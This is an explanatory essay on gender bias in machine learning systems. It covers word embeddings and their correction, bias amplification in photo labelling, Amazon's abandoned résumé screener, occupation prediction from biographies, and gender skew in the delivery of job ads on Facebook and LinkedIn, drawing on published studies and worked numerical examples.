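After the correction, crowd workers judged 6 percent of the top 150 pairs to be stereotyped, down from 19 percent. The embedding had paired "he" and "doctor" with "she" and "nurse", but after the correction "physician" replaced "nurse". Its scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed, and the largest difference was a drop from 54.5 to 54.1. The original vectors presumably predict news text better, since the computer fitted them to it, but that advantage made very little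 difference on these tests of usefulness.

Equalising can remove useful distinctions between words. "Grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation, but "grandmother" has no such meaning, and equalising erases that difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offered a softer correction, which preserved more of the original distances between words but removed less of the bias.

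### Whether an accurate record can fail to be neutral

Some of the associations match real statistics. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) studied a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words from the web. They measured how much closer each of 50 occupations lay to words such as "woman" and "she" than to words such as "man" and "he". The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the 2015 US labour statistics. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

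Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated the objection that an embedding merely reflects society, and that society should be corrected instead. They answered that less biased software could help a little with that, and that machine learning should at least not make matters worse. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were sceptical of correcting the vectors at all. They argued that someone using old job advertisements to work out whether men or women did a certain job needs these associations, while someone assessing applicants should not use them. They proposed leaving the associations in place and controlling how a system acts on them. Narayanan later said in Princeton University's *Biased bots* that designers need an explicit way to determine what is acceptable, which is close to what Kearns and Roth recommend.

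An embedding makes no decisions about people, so statistical parity and equal false rejection rates don't apply to it until somebody uses it. Its association between programming and men can be correct as a description of the labour market, since about 77 percent of American programmers are male, and recording that association is not in itself a failure of neutrality. But the association doesn't help a search engine determine whether John's page or Mary's is more relevant, because both pages already show that their owners are doctoral students in computer science. Ranking John first on that basis misapplies a fact about an occupation to a comparison of two individuals.

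The record is also less exact than a correlation of 0.90 may suggest. A correlation shows that occupations with more women tend to have vectors more strongly associated with women, but not that the differences are the right size. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's gender association in the vectors with the association that its neighbours in the text would justify. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors, so training did not strengthen the association. For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The association of "nurse" with women rose from 0.19 to 1.05.

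Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to the indirect similarity described above. "Nurse" moves closer to "woman" than their appearances together would explain, because the two words share many neighbours. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison relies on some estimated constants, but the contrast between neutral and stereotyped words is large. This suggests that an embedding can exaggerate stereotypes while leaving most of the vocabulary unaffected.

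### The dispute over analogies

The most famous example is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…", which the computer completed with "homemaker". It took the vector for "computer programmer", subtracted the vector for "man", added the vector for "woman" and looked for the nearest word.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code does not allow any of the three words in the question to be the answer. When they lifted the restriction, the answer was "computer programmer", and "he is to doctor as she is to…" produced "doctor" instead of "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned the restriction in an appendix, but Nissim and colleagues doubted that many people who repeated the examples knew of it.

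The unrestricted answers, including the one for "doctor", are not good evidence of neutrality either. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" usually changes a word's vector so little that the nearest word is still the original one. Without the restriction, the method also completes "man is to king as woman is to…" with "king", and its score on a standard set of analogies falls from 74 percent to 21 percent.

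The crowd workers' 150 pairs came from the other method, which looks for pairs instead of completing a question, but it too can only pair different words. Its output also depends on settings. For the female counterpart of "doctor", it gives "midwife" if the vocabulary is limited to the 50,000 most frequent words and "gynecologist" if it includes all of them. "Gynecologist" may reflect the sex of the patients more than that of the doctors. Nissim and colleagues also describe a study of racial stereotypes whose first version accidentally ran a query backwards. The researchers still reported a stereotype, which they found further down the list of answers.

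These criticisms remove the best-known evidence for the argument and make the figure of 29 stereotyped pairs in 150 a weaker measure of the embedding's bias. They do not affect the positions of occupations between "she" and "he" or the correlation with employment statistics, neither of which involves analogies. Nissim and colleagues also accept that embeddings encode human biases. The remaining evidence therefore still supports the weak reading, that accuracy does not guarantee neutrality.

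### What the correction left behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the correction had removed gender from the vectors or only from the one direction where researchers had measured it. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original embedding, excluding words gendered by definition, and had a computer sort the corrected vectors into two clusters without any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original leaning of 88.9 percent of them, compared with 98.3 percent before the correction and 50 percent expected from guessing.

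The correction removes only one of a vector's 300 dimensions. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still grouped with "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for sorting résumés could learn to favour men from such associations, even if it never receives an applicant's gender. Removing the dimension therefore has the same weakness as deleting the gender column from a loan application.

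Some of this grouping would exist without any prejudice, because nursing and caregiving are related activities and a useful embedding should place them near each other. The experiments do not separate this similarity from the grouping due to gender, so the 88.9 percent figure measures how much information remains, not how much harm it would do.

The result both supports and complicates Kearns and Roth's argument, because their principle that nobody should expect a property they did not ask for also applies to the remedy. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked for neutral words to be equally distant from the two members of each gendered pair, and they got that and little else. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting the directions defined by a set of word pairs is equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to those pairs. The proof does not cover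 other pairs, so a correction based on "man" and "woman" may leave a difference between "policeman" and "policewoman".

Later researchers disagreed about how much to remove. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) recommends subtracting the gender direction from every word, including those gendered by definition, and claims that this avoids the leftover bias Gonen and Goldberg found. *OSCaR* (2020) argues that removing this much also weakens valid associations, such as the one between "pregnant" and "female", which a program may need to work out who a sentence is about.

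The choice of which words to correct matters as much as the arithmetic. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that Bolukbasi's extended list of properly gendered words left out "godfather" and included "wolf cub". With that list, the correction preserved 16.5 percent of strong, appropriate analogies and 80 percent of strong, biased ones. With a different rule for choosing the words and the same subtraction, it preserved 94.9 percent of the appropriate analogies and 36.7 percent of the biased ones.

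### Amplification in labelled photographs

An embedding can be biased simply because the text it was trained on is biased. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed that a system can also produce more imbalance than its training data contain. They studied a program that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, among other things. They used about 60,000 photographs covering 212 activities, many of which were strongly associated with one sex.

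Men made up 33 percent of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16 percent in the program's predictions for new photographs. (The 68 percent in the study's abstract is the gap between women's 84 percent and men's 16 percent.) For serving, men's share fell from 40 percent to 12 percent. For tuning, as of an instrument or engine, it rose from 88 percent to 100 percent. On average, the predictions shifted 5 percentage points towards the already dominant sex, and the shift was larger for the most unbalanced activities. Only 46 percent of the activities showed this amplification, compared with 66 percent of the objects in a second task, naming objects in pictures of people.

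A simple case shows how the pursuit of accuracy can cause this. Suppose that two thirds of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and that a picture gives no other clue to the cook's gender. Answering "woman" every time is right 67 percent of the time. Answering "woman" at random for two thirds of the pictures would preserve the true proportions, but it would be right only

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

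or 56 percent of the time. The most accurate rule therefore turns a two-thirds majority into unanimity.

Now suppose that half the pictures show the cook's gender clearly and the other half give no clue. The most accurate rule labels the clear pictures correctly and labels everyone else a woman. Men then make up 17 percent of the predicted cooks, close to what Zhao and colleagues observed, though their photographs surely did not split this evenly. The rule mislabels half of the men and none of the women, so it both exaggerates the imbalance and violates equal error rates.

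The exaggeration arises when the program has to give a single answer for each picture. If it reported a 67 percent chance of a woman for each unclear picture, its probabilities would add up to the right number of women and men. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when categories are hard to tell apart, even the best possible classifier may choose one label nearly every time, although that label is only slightly more common. More careful training would not remove this kind of amplification, because some errors are unavoidable and choosing the more common label when the categories are unclear produces the fewest.

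As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues required the share of men in the predictions for each activity to be within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. As in the college example, they converted this constraint into penalties with adjustable weights. But they applied the penalties to the finished program's answers, over a whole batch of photographs, without retraining it. Raising the score for "man" in cooking pictures changes the least certain labels first.

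On photographs reserved for testing, the constraint reduced average amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects. The program's accuracy on activities fell from 24.14 percent to 24.01 percent, and its score on objects fell from 45.40 to 45.38. But men's share of predicted cooks rose only from 16 percent to 20 percent, and 102 of the 212 activities still missed the target, compared with 149 before.

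This is the tradeoff Kearns describes, in which optimizing for accuracy causes a large social harm for a gain of a small fraction of a percent. It supports the strong reading for this program and suggests that much of the harm could have been avoided with little loss of accuracy. The target was modest, though, because a program that met it perfectly would still label about two thirds of cooks as women, which is correct if two thirds of them are. Requiring equal numbers of men and women would have made the program mislabel people.

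### When amplification occurs

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied what drives amplification by replacing gender with two groups they could control, inverted and normal images. They divided pictures of clothing, animals and other objects into two classes for a program to tell apart, and inverted more of the pictures in one class than in the other. By changing the size of this difference, they could make group membership as informative about the class as they liked.

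The programs consistently exaggerated the connection between group and class, except when the groups were equally common in both classes, so there was no bias to amplify, or when group and class coincided completely, so the connection could not be any stronger. Early in training, the programs relied heavily on whether a picture was inverted, because this was easy to detect and reduced errors quickly. As they learned to recognise the objects themselves, accuracy rose and amplification declined, although amplification increased slightly again near the end.

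Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the program had to detect inversion and the object determined the group. In the early stages, the program's bias was now weaker than the bias in the data. In experiments with blended images, too, amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. A program that recognises a person's gender more easily than what they are doing is therefore a likely candidate for amplifying bias.

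Very small models amplified bias because they could detect little besides the group, and very large ones sometimes amplified it because they could use both signals. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical account of how model size interacts with other influences, such as unequal group sizes and label errors.

These findings count against a general version of the strong reading. For much of the training, amplification fell as accuracy rose, because the program was replacing a crude clue with a better one. But when Hall and colleagues varied a setting that limits how large a model's adjustable numbers can grow, the value that gave the highest accuracy was not the one that gave the least amplification. A designer can look for a compromise by testing several settings, but only with records of which group each person belongs to.

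## Amazon's résumé screener

In 2014 Amazon began building a program to pick out candidates worth hiring. Unlike word embeddings and photo labels, it was meant to help make decisions about people. It gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's". Kearns and Roth use the case to show how bias can arise without anyone intending it.

### What Reuters reported

Almost everything the public knows about the project comes from one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the work. They described a team of about a dozen in Edinburgh that wanted software to search the web for promising candidates. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One source said everyone wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the five people to hire.

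The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. They favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources did not name, and résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain".

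By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. Engineers edited the programs to ignore certain gendered terms, but the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and sources said that the results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version of the tool for simple tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

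According to the sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. So it is unclear whether any woman missed out on an interview because of the tool.

### What the models were predicting

A supervised learner needs a right answer for each past case, which the mortgage example called y. Dastin does not say what Amazon used as y, and Amazon never published a technical account. Outsiders also don't know which learning method the team used, how many women were in the records, how large the penalty for "women's" was, or whether the engineers retrained the models after editing them.

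Later writers have explained the tool's bias in different ways. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, treats the tool as a search for résumés like those in the training data and argues that such a search is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, say instead that the model learned from hiring records that men were more likely to be hired.

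These accounts imply different causes. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women with similar qualifications applied, and that recruiters hired 10 percent of each. Nine-tenths of the new employees would be men, but women and men would have had the same chance of being hired. Scoring women lower would therefore not help a model predict the recruiters' decisions. It would help only if recruiters had hired women at a lower rate than men.

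A model that scores résumés by their resemblance to those of past engineers would give women lower scores even if recruiters had been perfectly fair. The word "women's" is rare on the résumés of a mostly male workforce, so a résumé that contains it resembles them less. Dastin attributes the bias to the male majority among past applicants, which is a better explanation if the models scored resemblance than if they predicted hiring decisions. Chance may also have contributed, since some of the 500 models probably had very few women's résumés to learn from, and a model with thousands of adjustable weights can easily penalize a rare word by accident.

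### Kearns and Roth's reading

Kearns and Roth argue in their book that sexism would have been a more comforting explanation for the tool's bias, which they call "the natural if unexpected outcome" of professionals carefully applying rigorous methods. strategy+business' *The algorithmic trade-off between accuracy and ethics* (2020) quotes the passage. They made the same point in an essay on regulation, Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, where they found no malice or obvious negligence behind the tool. Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth discuss the ethics* records that both men became Amazon Scholars, academics who also work with the company, within about a year of the book's publication.

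Kearns and Roth are probably right about intent, since nothing in the Reuters story suggests that anyone set out to exclude women. Their claim about careful work is harder to accept. Engineers who follow textbook methods rigorously would normally test whether a model's recommendations are any good, and according to the sources, these were close to useless. The team may have done everything properly but had poor data. It may also have chosen a target that had little to do with being good at the job, and choosing the target is part of the designer's work.

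In their 2020 letter to researchers, Kearns and Roth describe two separate ways in which standard methods go wrong. Designers can choose the wrong target by using convenient data that measure a stand-in for what they want to predict, such as arrests in place of crimes. They can also leave out a constraint, so that the search produces a model with properties nobody asked for.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine a model that predicts its target perfectly. If the target is past hiring decisions and the recruiters were biased, a perfect model would reproduce their bias exactly, so greater accuracy would make the unfairness worse. In the admissions example, the target was success at the college, which is a sound target. A perfect model would reject no qualified woman, and the unfairness came from having to use one cut-off for everybody.

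By this test, the Amazon tool probably had the wrong target. Resemblance to past engineers and approval by past recruiters both fail the test. Even a perfect measure of resemblance would give a brilliant woman a lower score for being unusual. If the team did have a sound target, such as later job performance, the near-random results suggest that the models predicted it badly.

This makes the case weaker evidence for Kearns and Roth's argument than its fame suggests. It supports the weak reading, since nobody asked for gender neutrality and the tool did not provide it. But the strong reading requires that neutrality reduces accuracy, and a tool that could hardly identify qualified people cannot show that. Roth said at Brookings that problems with the data and the target come before any trade-off, and Amazon's team had not yet solved those problems.

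### Whether a constraint could repair a wrong target

A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for biased records. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study what happens when training data misrepresent one group. One of their examples is a résumé scorer trained on a biased hiring manager's ratings.

Suppose 1,200 men and 120 women apply for a job, and half of each group have promising résumés. Two-thirds of the promising applicants would do the job well, and so would one-third of the rest. The manager rates the men correctly but wrongly records half of the capable women, chosen at random, as unsuitable. Of the 60 promising women, 40 are capable, but the manager records only 20 as suitable. The model that makes the fewest errors, as measured against these records, therefore rejects every woman.

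Suppose that the designer requires equal false rejection rates, measured in the same flawed records. The right rule, which accepts everyone with a promising résumé, turns down 200 of the 600 men recorded as suitable and 10 of the 30 women. That is one-third in both cases, so the rule meets the constraint. To keep rejecting every woman, the model would also have to reject every man. Compared with the right rule, that would avoid 20 recorded mistakes among women but add 200 among men. The constrained search therefore selects the right rule, and the model becomes more accurate about who can really do the job.

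Blum and Stangl prove that this works for a range of biases, including one that leaves many capable members of the disadvantaged group out of the records. Statistical parity does not work under such broad conditions. The proof assumes that the two groups are equally qualified, that the best rule for each has the same error rate, that the favoured group is large enough, that outcomes are not too unpredictable, and that data are unlimited.

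It also matters that the manager mistakenly rejects capable women at random. If the manager instead approved only the capable women whose résumés read like men's, a model could meet the constraint by accepting the same women and rejecting the others, and no one could detect the problem from the flawed records. A constraint on gender also cannot fix a target that is wrong for everyone. Even if Amazon had required the tool to recommend women and men at equal rates, the tool would still have recommended unqualified people of both sexes.

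*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) notes that the most accurate constrained rule can require a separate threshold for each group. Laws that require gender-blind decisions may forbid that. In the example with the biased manager, though, hiding gender from the model would have worked as well as the constraint. It would have learned mainly from the correctly rated men and accepted everyone with a promising résumé. But this works only if nothing else on the résumé reveals the applicant's gender.

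### How a résumé reveals gender

On a résumé, "women's" and the name of a women's college are strong proxies for gender. Most others are weak, but they add up. Suppose that a résumé contains ten words, each 1.3 times as common on women's résumés as on men's, and that they occur independently of one another. If half of all applicants are women, the odds that a woman wrote this résumé are

1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8 to 1

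or about 93 percent. Deleting one of the words lowers the figure only to 91 percent.

If the records give women lower ratings than equally qualified men, every word that is more common among women predicts a lower rating, and training attaches a small penalty to it. The model learns these penalties without having to infer anyone's gender separately. When engineers delete the strongest proxy for gender and retrain the model, some of its penalty moves to words that often appear with it, so Amazon's edits could not guarantee neutrality.

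Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much information must be removed from résumés before a classifier can no longer detect gender. From 709,000 résumés submitted to eight American IT firms, they matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, education and skills, so that the comparison wouldn't simply reflect different careers. They then trained classifiers to tell the men's résumés from the women's. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than it rates a randomly chosen man's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

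| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a neural network for long documents | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.72 |
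| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.54 |

The more powerful classifier could still detect much of the gender information that the deletions had hidden from the simple one. Its most revealing words included "ballet", "receptionist" and "wellesley" (a women's college) for women, and "eagle", "scout" and "forklift" for men. Replacing ordinary word embeddings with ones corrected by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method hardly helped, lowering a classifier's score only from 0.68 to 0.67. The figures for the longest deletions probably overstate how well the method works, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after each round, and a retrained model might have found new proxies.

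They also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms called back. Deleting words that revealed gender did not reduce the model's performance until the AUROC for predicting gender had fallen to about 0.7. Much of the information about gender was therefore of no use in predicting callbacks, which counts against the idea that neutrality always reduces performance. Deleting more words did reduce the model's performance, because those words also carried information about the job.

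### Occupations in online biographies

Since Amazon's data are secret, the best public test of a similar system is an experiment by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 English-language biographies from a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiters face this task when they search the web for candidates. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography.

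The people's stated occupations are the right answers, and a model that always identified them would treat men and women alike. Any unfairness must therefore come from how a model makes its mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the model correctly places there. If being recognised is the favourable decision, this is 1 minus the false rejection rate. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest model, which looks only at which words appear, recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones. For every 1,000 surgeons, the figures work out as follows:

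| | Surgeons | Recognised | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 854 | 606 | 248 |
| Women | 146 | 80 | 66 |

A recruiter who relied on the model would get a list of 686 surgeons, of whom 80 (11.6 percent) are women. If the model recognized female surgeons at the same rate as male surgeons, the list would include 104 women.

Training a model for accuracy can produce such a gap even when the records contain no errors. Suppose that a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, and that half of all physicians are women (an invented figure). The pronoun "she" then lowers the chance that the person is a surgeon from 50 to 23 percent, and "he" raises it to 63 percent. To make the fewest errors, the model has to classify the man as a surgeon and the woman as a physician.

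The same pattern appeared across occupations. The fewer women an occupation had, the further the model's recognition rate for women fell below its rate for men, and in occupations with few men, the rate for men was lower. The correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of model. Swapping the pronouns and deleting first names changed between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of the predictions. For example, the simplest model then correctly labelled as pastors some women it had previously labelled as teachers.

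The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from all the biographies and trained the models again. The gaps shrank, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. This result goes against Kearns and Roth's warning that hiding gender can make disparities worse, although they didn't claim that it always does. It also means that the models had been using pronouns in a way that added very little accuracy and considerably disadvantaged the less common sex, much as Kearns describes.

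But large gaps remained in some occupations, and the correlations fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. A separate model could still identify the gender of a biography's subject 68 percent of the time, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The words it relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother", which the researchers had not deleted. When they compared neural networks trained with and without the explicit gender words, the one trained without them gave more weight to "women" in every occupation, which is direct evidence of a model relying more on a proxy after a stronger clue is removed.

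Proxies may not explain all of the remaining gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialities or describe themselves differently. If most surgeons in the data are men, a model learns to recognise surgeons mainly from men's biographies, and it may miss a woman in a less common speciality even if it cannot infer her gender. A list of forbidden words would not solve this problem. A constraint on the true positive rates would address the gap directly, whatever its cause, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not try one.

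The gap also grows if one model's choices become the next one's candidates. The ratio of women to men among the people recognised is

(women / men in the occupation) × (women's true positive rate / men's true positive rate)

For surgeons, each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by 54.5/71, or 0.77. If the rates stayed the same, women's share would fall from 14.6 percent to 11.6 percent after one round and about 9 percent after two. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the gap depended on women's current share, and imbalances again grew with each round. They consider this especially objectionable where past discrimination caused the imbalance, because the model then adds to an existing injustice.

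## Job advertisements shown to men and women

Recruiters can choose only among people who apply or turn up in a search, and many people learn of vacancies from advertisements on social media. The platform decides which users see each advertisement, partly by using learned models to predict who will click. Researchers have tested these systems by buying advertisements and recording how many men and women saw them. Their experiments suggest that unequal exposure has two separate causes, the platform's predictions and the prices other advertisers will pay for women's attention.

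### How a platform chooses who sees an advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook supplies the text and picture, chooses a target audience and a budget, and picks an objective, such as reaching as many people as possible or getting as many clicks as possible. The target determines only who is eligible to see the advertisement. Whenever an eligible user opens a page with a free slot, Facebook holds an auction among all the advertisements aimed at that user, and it usually sets the bids on the advertisers' behalf. The advertisement with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

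total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

In an invented example, an employer bids $1 per click on a job advertisement, and the quality score is zero. Facebook predicts that 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women would click, so showing the advertisement is worth 2 cents for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is always worth 1.7 cents, the employer wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. The same thing happens if men and women are equally likely to click, at 2 percent, but rivals offer 1.7 cents for men and 2.3 cents for women. In practice, the value of rival advertisements varies from user to user, so the split is rarely total. But each slot has only one winner, so a modest difference in predicted clicks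 or prices can produce a large difference in exposure.

The favourable decision here is to show someone a job advertisement. Neutrality most naturally means a form of statistical parity, in which eligible women and eligible men are equally likely to see the advertisement, but the formula does not require this.

### A science careers advertisement in 191 countries

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the same Facebook advertisement, with the words "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and aimed it at all adults. The website offered up to 20 cents per click. It raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, where too few people had seen the advertisement after a week.

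Facebook showed the job advertisement 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28 percent more often to men. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45 percent.

Lambrecht and Tucker looked for the cause of the gap. Women's average click rate was 0.167 percent, against 0.131 percent for men, so a lack of interest did not explain it. Women were not scarce on Facebook either, and by most measures they used it more actively than men. The gap was no larger in countries where women had less education or a smaller share of jobs, which counts against the idea that the algorithm had learned local prejudice. That test is fairly weak, though, because the World Bank had no such figures for more than half of the countries.

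The remaining explanation was that advertisements cost more to show to women. Facebook's suggested bid averaged 45 cents and was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was especially large for women aged 25 to 44. The website paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, but it had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it probably lost the auctions in which showing the advertisement to a woman cost more. Much of the competition to reach women may come from retailers. At one online shop for household goods, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their basket.

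Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive because they could not observe the auctions. It also calls for caution because they measured how often women actually clicked, whereas the auction uses a prediction of how likely they are to click. If Facebook wrongly predicted that women would be uninterested in science careers, the advertisement would have had a lower value in auctions for women, regardless of what rivals bid.

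The pattern also appeared on other platforms. On Google's display network, which places advertisements on other websites, men saw a similar advertisement 38,000 times and women about 27,000 times, although women were much more likely to click. Twitter also showed it more often to men. Instagram showed it to men about six times as often as to women, but men clicked more often there, so predictions of clicks may have added to the gap.

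In their essay on regulation for Brookings, Kearns and Roth discuss a study of this kind, which they describe as a test of Google search results. They concede that the platform's algorithms are not "exclusively or even primarily" to blame, and attribute at least part of the gap to advertisers' willingness to pay more for women's clicks. They still want regulators to measure such gaps, because people have to discover a bias before they can understand it.

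At the actual click rates and 20 cents per click, a thousand showings of the science advertisement were worth about 33 cents for women and 26 cents for men. Accurate predictions would therefore have favoured women, and the skew would have come from what rival advertisers were willing to pay. The case supports a broad version of the weak reading, that an objective which leaves out neutrality does not guarantee it, but not the claim that accuracy tends to destroy neutrality.

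Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the algorithm would not have exposed the problem, because readers of the code would have found only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down. The researchers tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. Facebook refused the advertisement because its rules, which follow US employment law, forbid advertisers to exclude either sex from a job advertisement. As with the ban on separate admissions cut-offs, a rule against treating men and women differently prevented them from correcting the imbalance in who saw the advertisement.

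### Facebook's guesses about who is interested

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) found more evidence in *Discrimination through optimization* that prices affect who sees an advertisement. They ran one advertisement with daily budgets ranging from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at the highest, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

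But prices alone could not explain the results when they advertised eleven kinds of job. They used the same audience, budget and running time for every job, with five different pictures for each, and all the advertisements competed against the same other advertisements. The audience for lumber jobs was more than 90 percent male, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was as much as 85 percent female. If high prices for women had been the only cause, every advertisement would have skewed towards men to a similar degree.

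The content of an advertisement, mainly its picture, affected whom Facebook showed it to. With neither text nor pictures, an advertisement linking to a bodybuilding website reached an audience of 48 percent men, and one linking to a magazine site with cosmetics content reached 40 percent men. With both added, the bodybuilding advertisement reached more than 75 percent men and the cosmetics one more than 90 percent women. The skew appeared from the start, before many users had reacted. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, although how often men and women clicked did not change significantly.

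To check whether software was classifying the pictures, Ali and colleagues made some of them 98 percent transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained an image that would stereotypically interest men or women. When the researchers targeted all adult users in the United States, the audience was about 60 percent men for advertisements with the masculine images and about 45 percent men for those with the feminine images. The results were nearly the same whether or not people could see the images.

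Users had no reason to prefer one white square to another, so the unequal delivery in this test could not have come from accurate predictions of their responses. More accurate predictions would have made delivery more equal. Ordinary job advertisements may be different, because men may really click more often on advertisements for lumber jobs. If they do, an accurate model would also show those advertisements mainly to men. The experiment does not show how much of the skew in job advertisements comes from correct predictions and how much from stereotyped guesses.

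### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could defend showing lumberjack ads mostly to men by arguing that more men than women are qualified for the job. US employment law allows an employer to prefer one sex where the job genuinely requires it, and a platform might claim the same exception. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an experiment to rule out this defence. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but came from employers or industries with different shares of women.

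| Job | Mostly male workforce | Workforce with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: more than half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women are 17.9% of sales staff in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: women are 62% of sales staff in jewellery shops |

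Both advertisements in a pair ran at the same time and had the same target audience. An outsider cannot tell what share of the qualified users online at the time were women, but that share is the same for both advertisements. With neutral delivery, women should therefore make up the same share of the people who saw each advertisement. The researchers tested whether the observed difference was too large to be due to chance.

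On Facebook, the skew was significant in all nine runs, three for each kind of job. The advertisement for the employer or industry with more women always reached a higher share of women. In these runs, the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but the skew was still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. An employer who asks for likely applicants may therefore increase the imbalance without knowing it, but the platform's own choices produce some of it either way.

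The researchers also asked LinkedIn to find likely applicants, and only one of nine runs crossed the threshold, barely. Nine tests at the usual 5 percent level have about a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The LinkedIn results show that a platform can seek applicants without producing a large gender skew.

The LinkedIn test could have missed a smaller gender difference in who saw the advertisements. LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the gender of viewers, so the researchers targeted only men in half of North Carolina's counties and only women in the other half, and inferred gender from location. They had no usable location for roughly a third to two-fifths of the showings. In one run, women made up 54 percent of the identified audience for Instacart and 49 percent for Domino's. Each advertisement had fewer than 500 identified showings, so that difference could be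 real or due to chance.

The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may prefer vacancies at Netflix over those at Nvidia more than men do, perhaps because they know more women who work at Netflix. The Facebook results could therefore reflect accurate predictions of who will click, but Imana and colleagues argue that accuracy would not excuse them. A platform that shows women fewer vacancies at mostly male companies, because women have clicked on fewer of them before, makes it harder for those companies to hire women.

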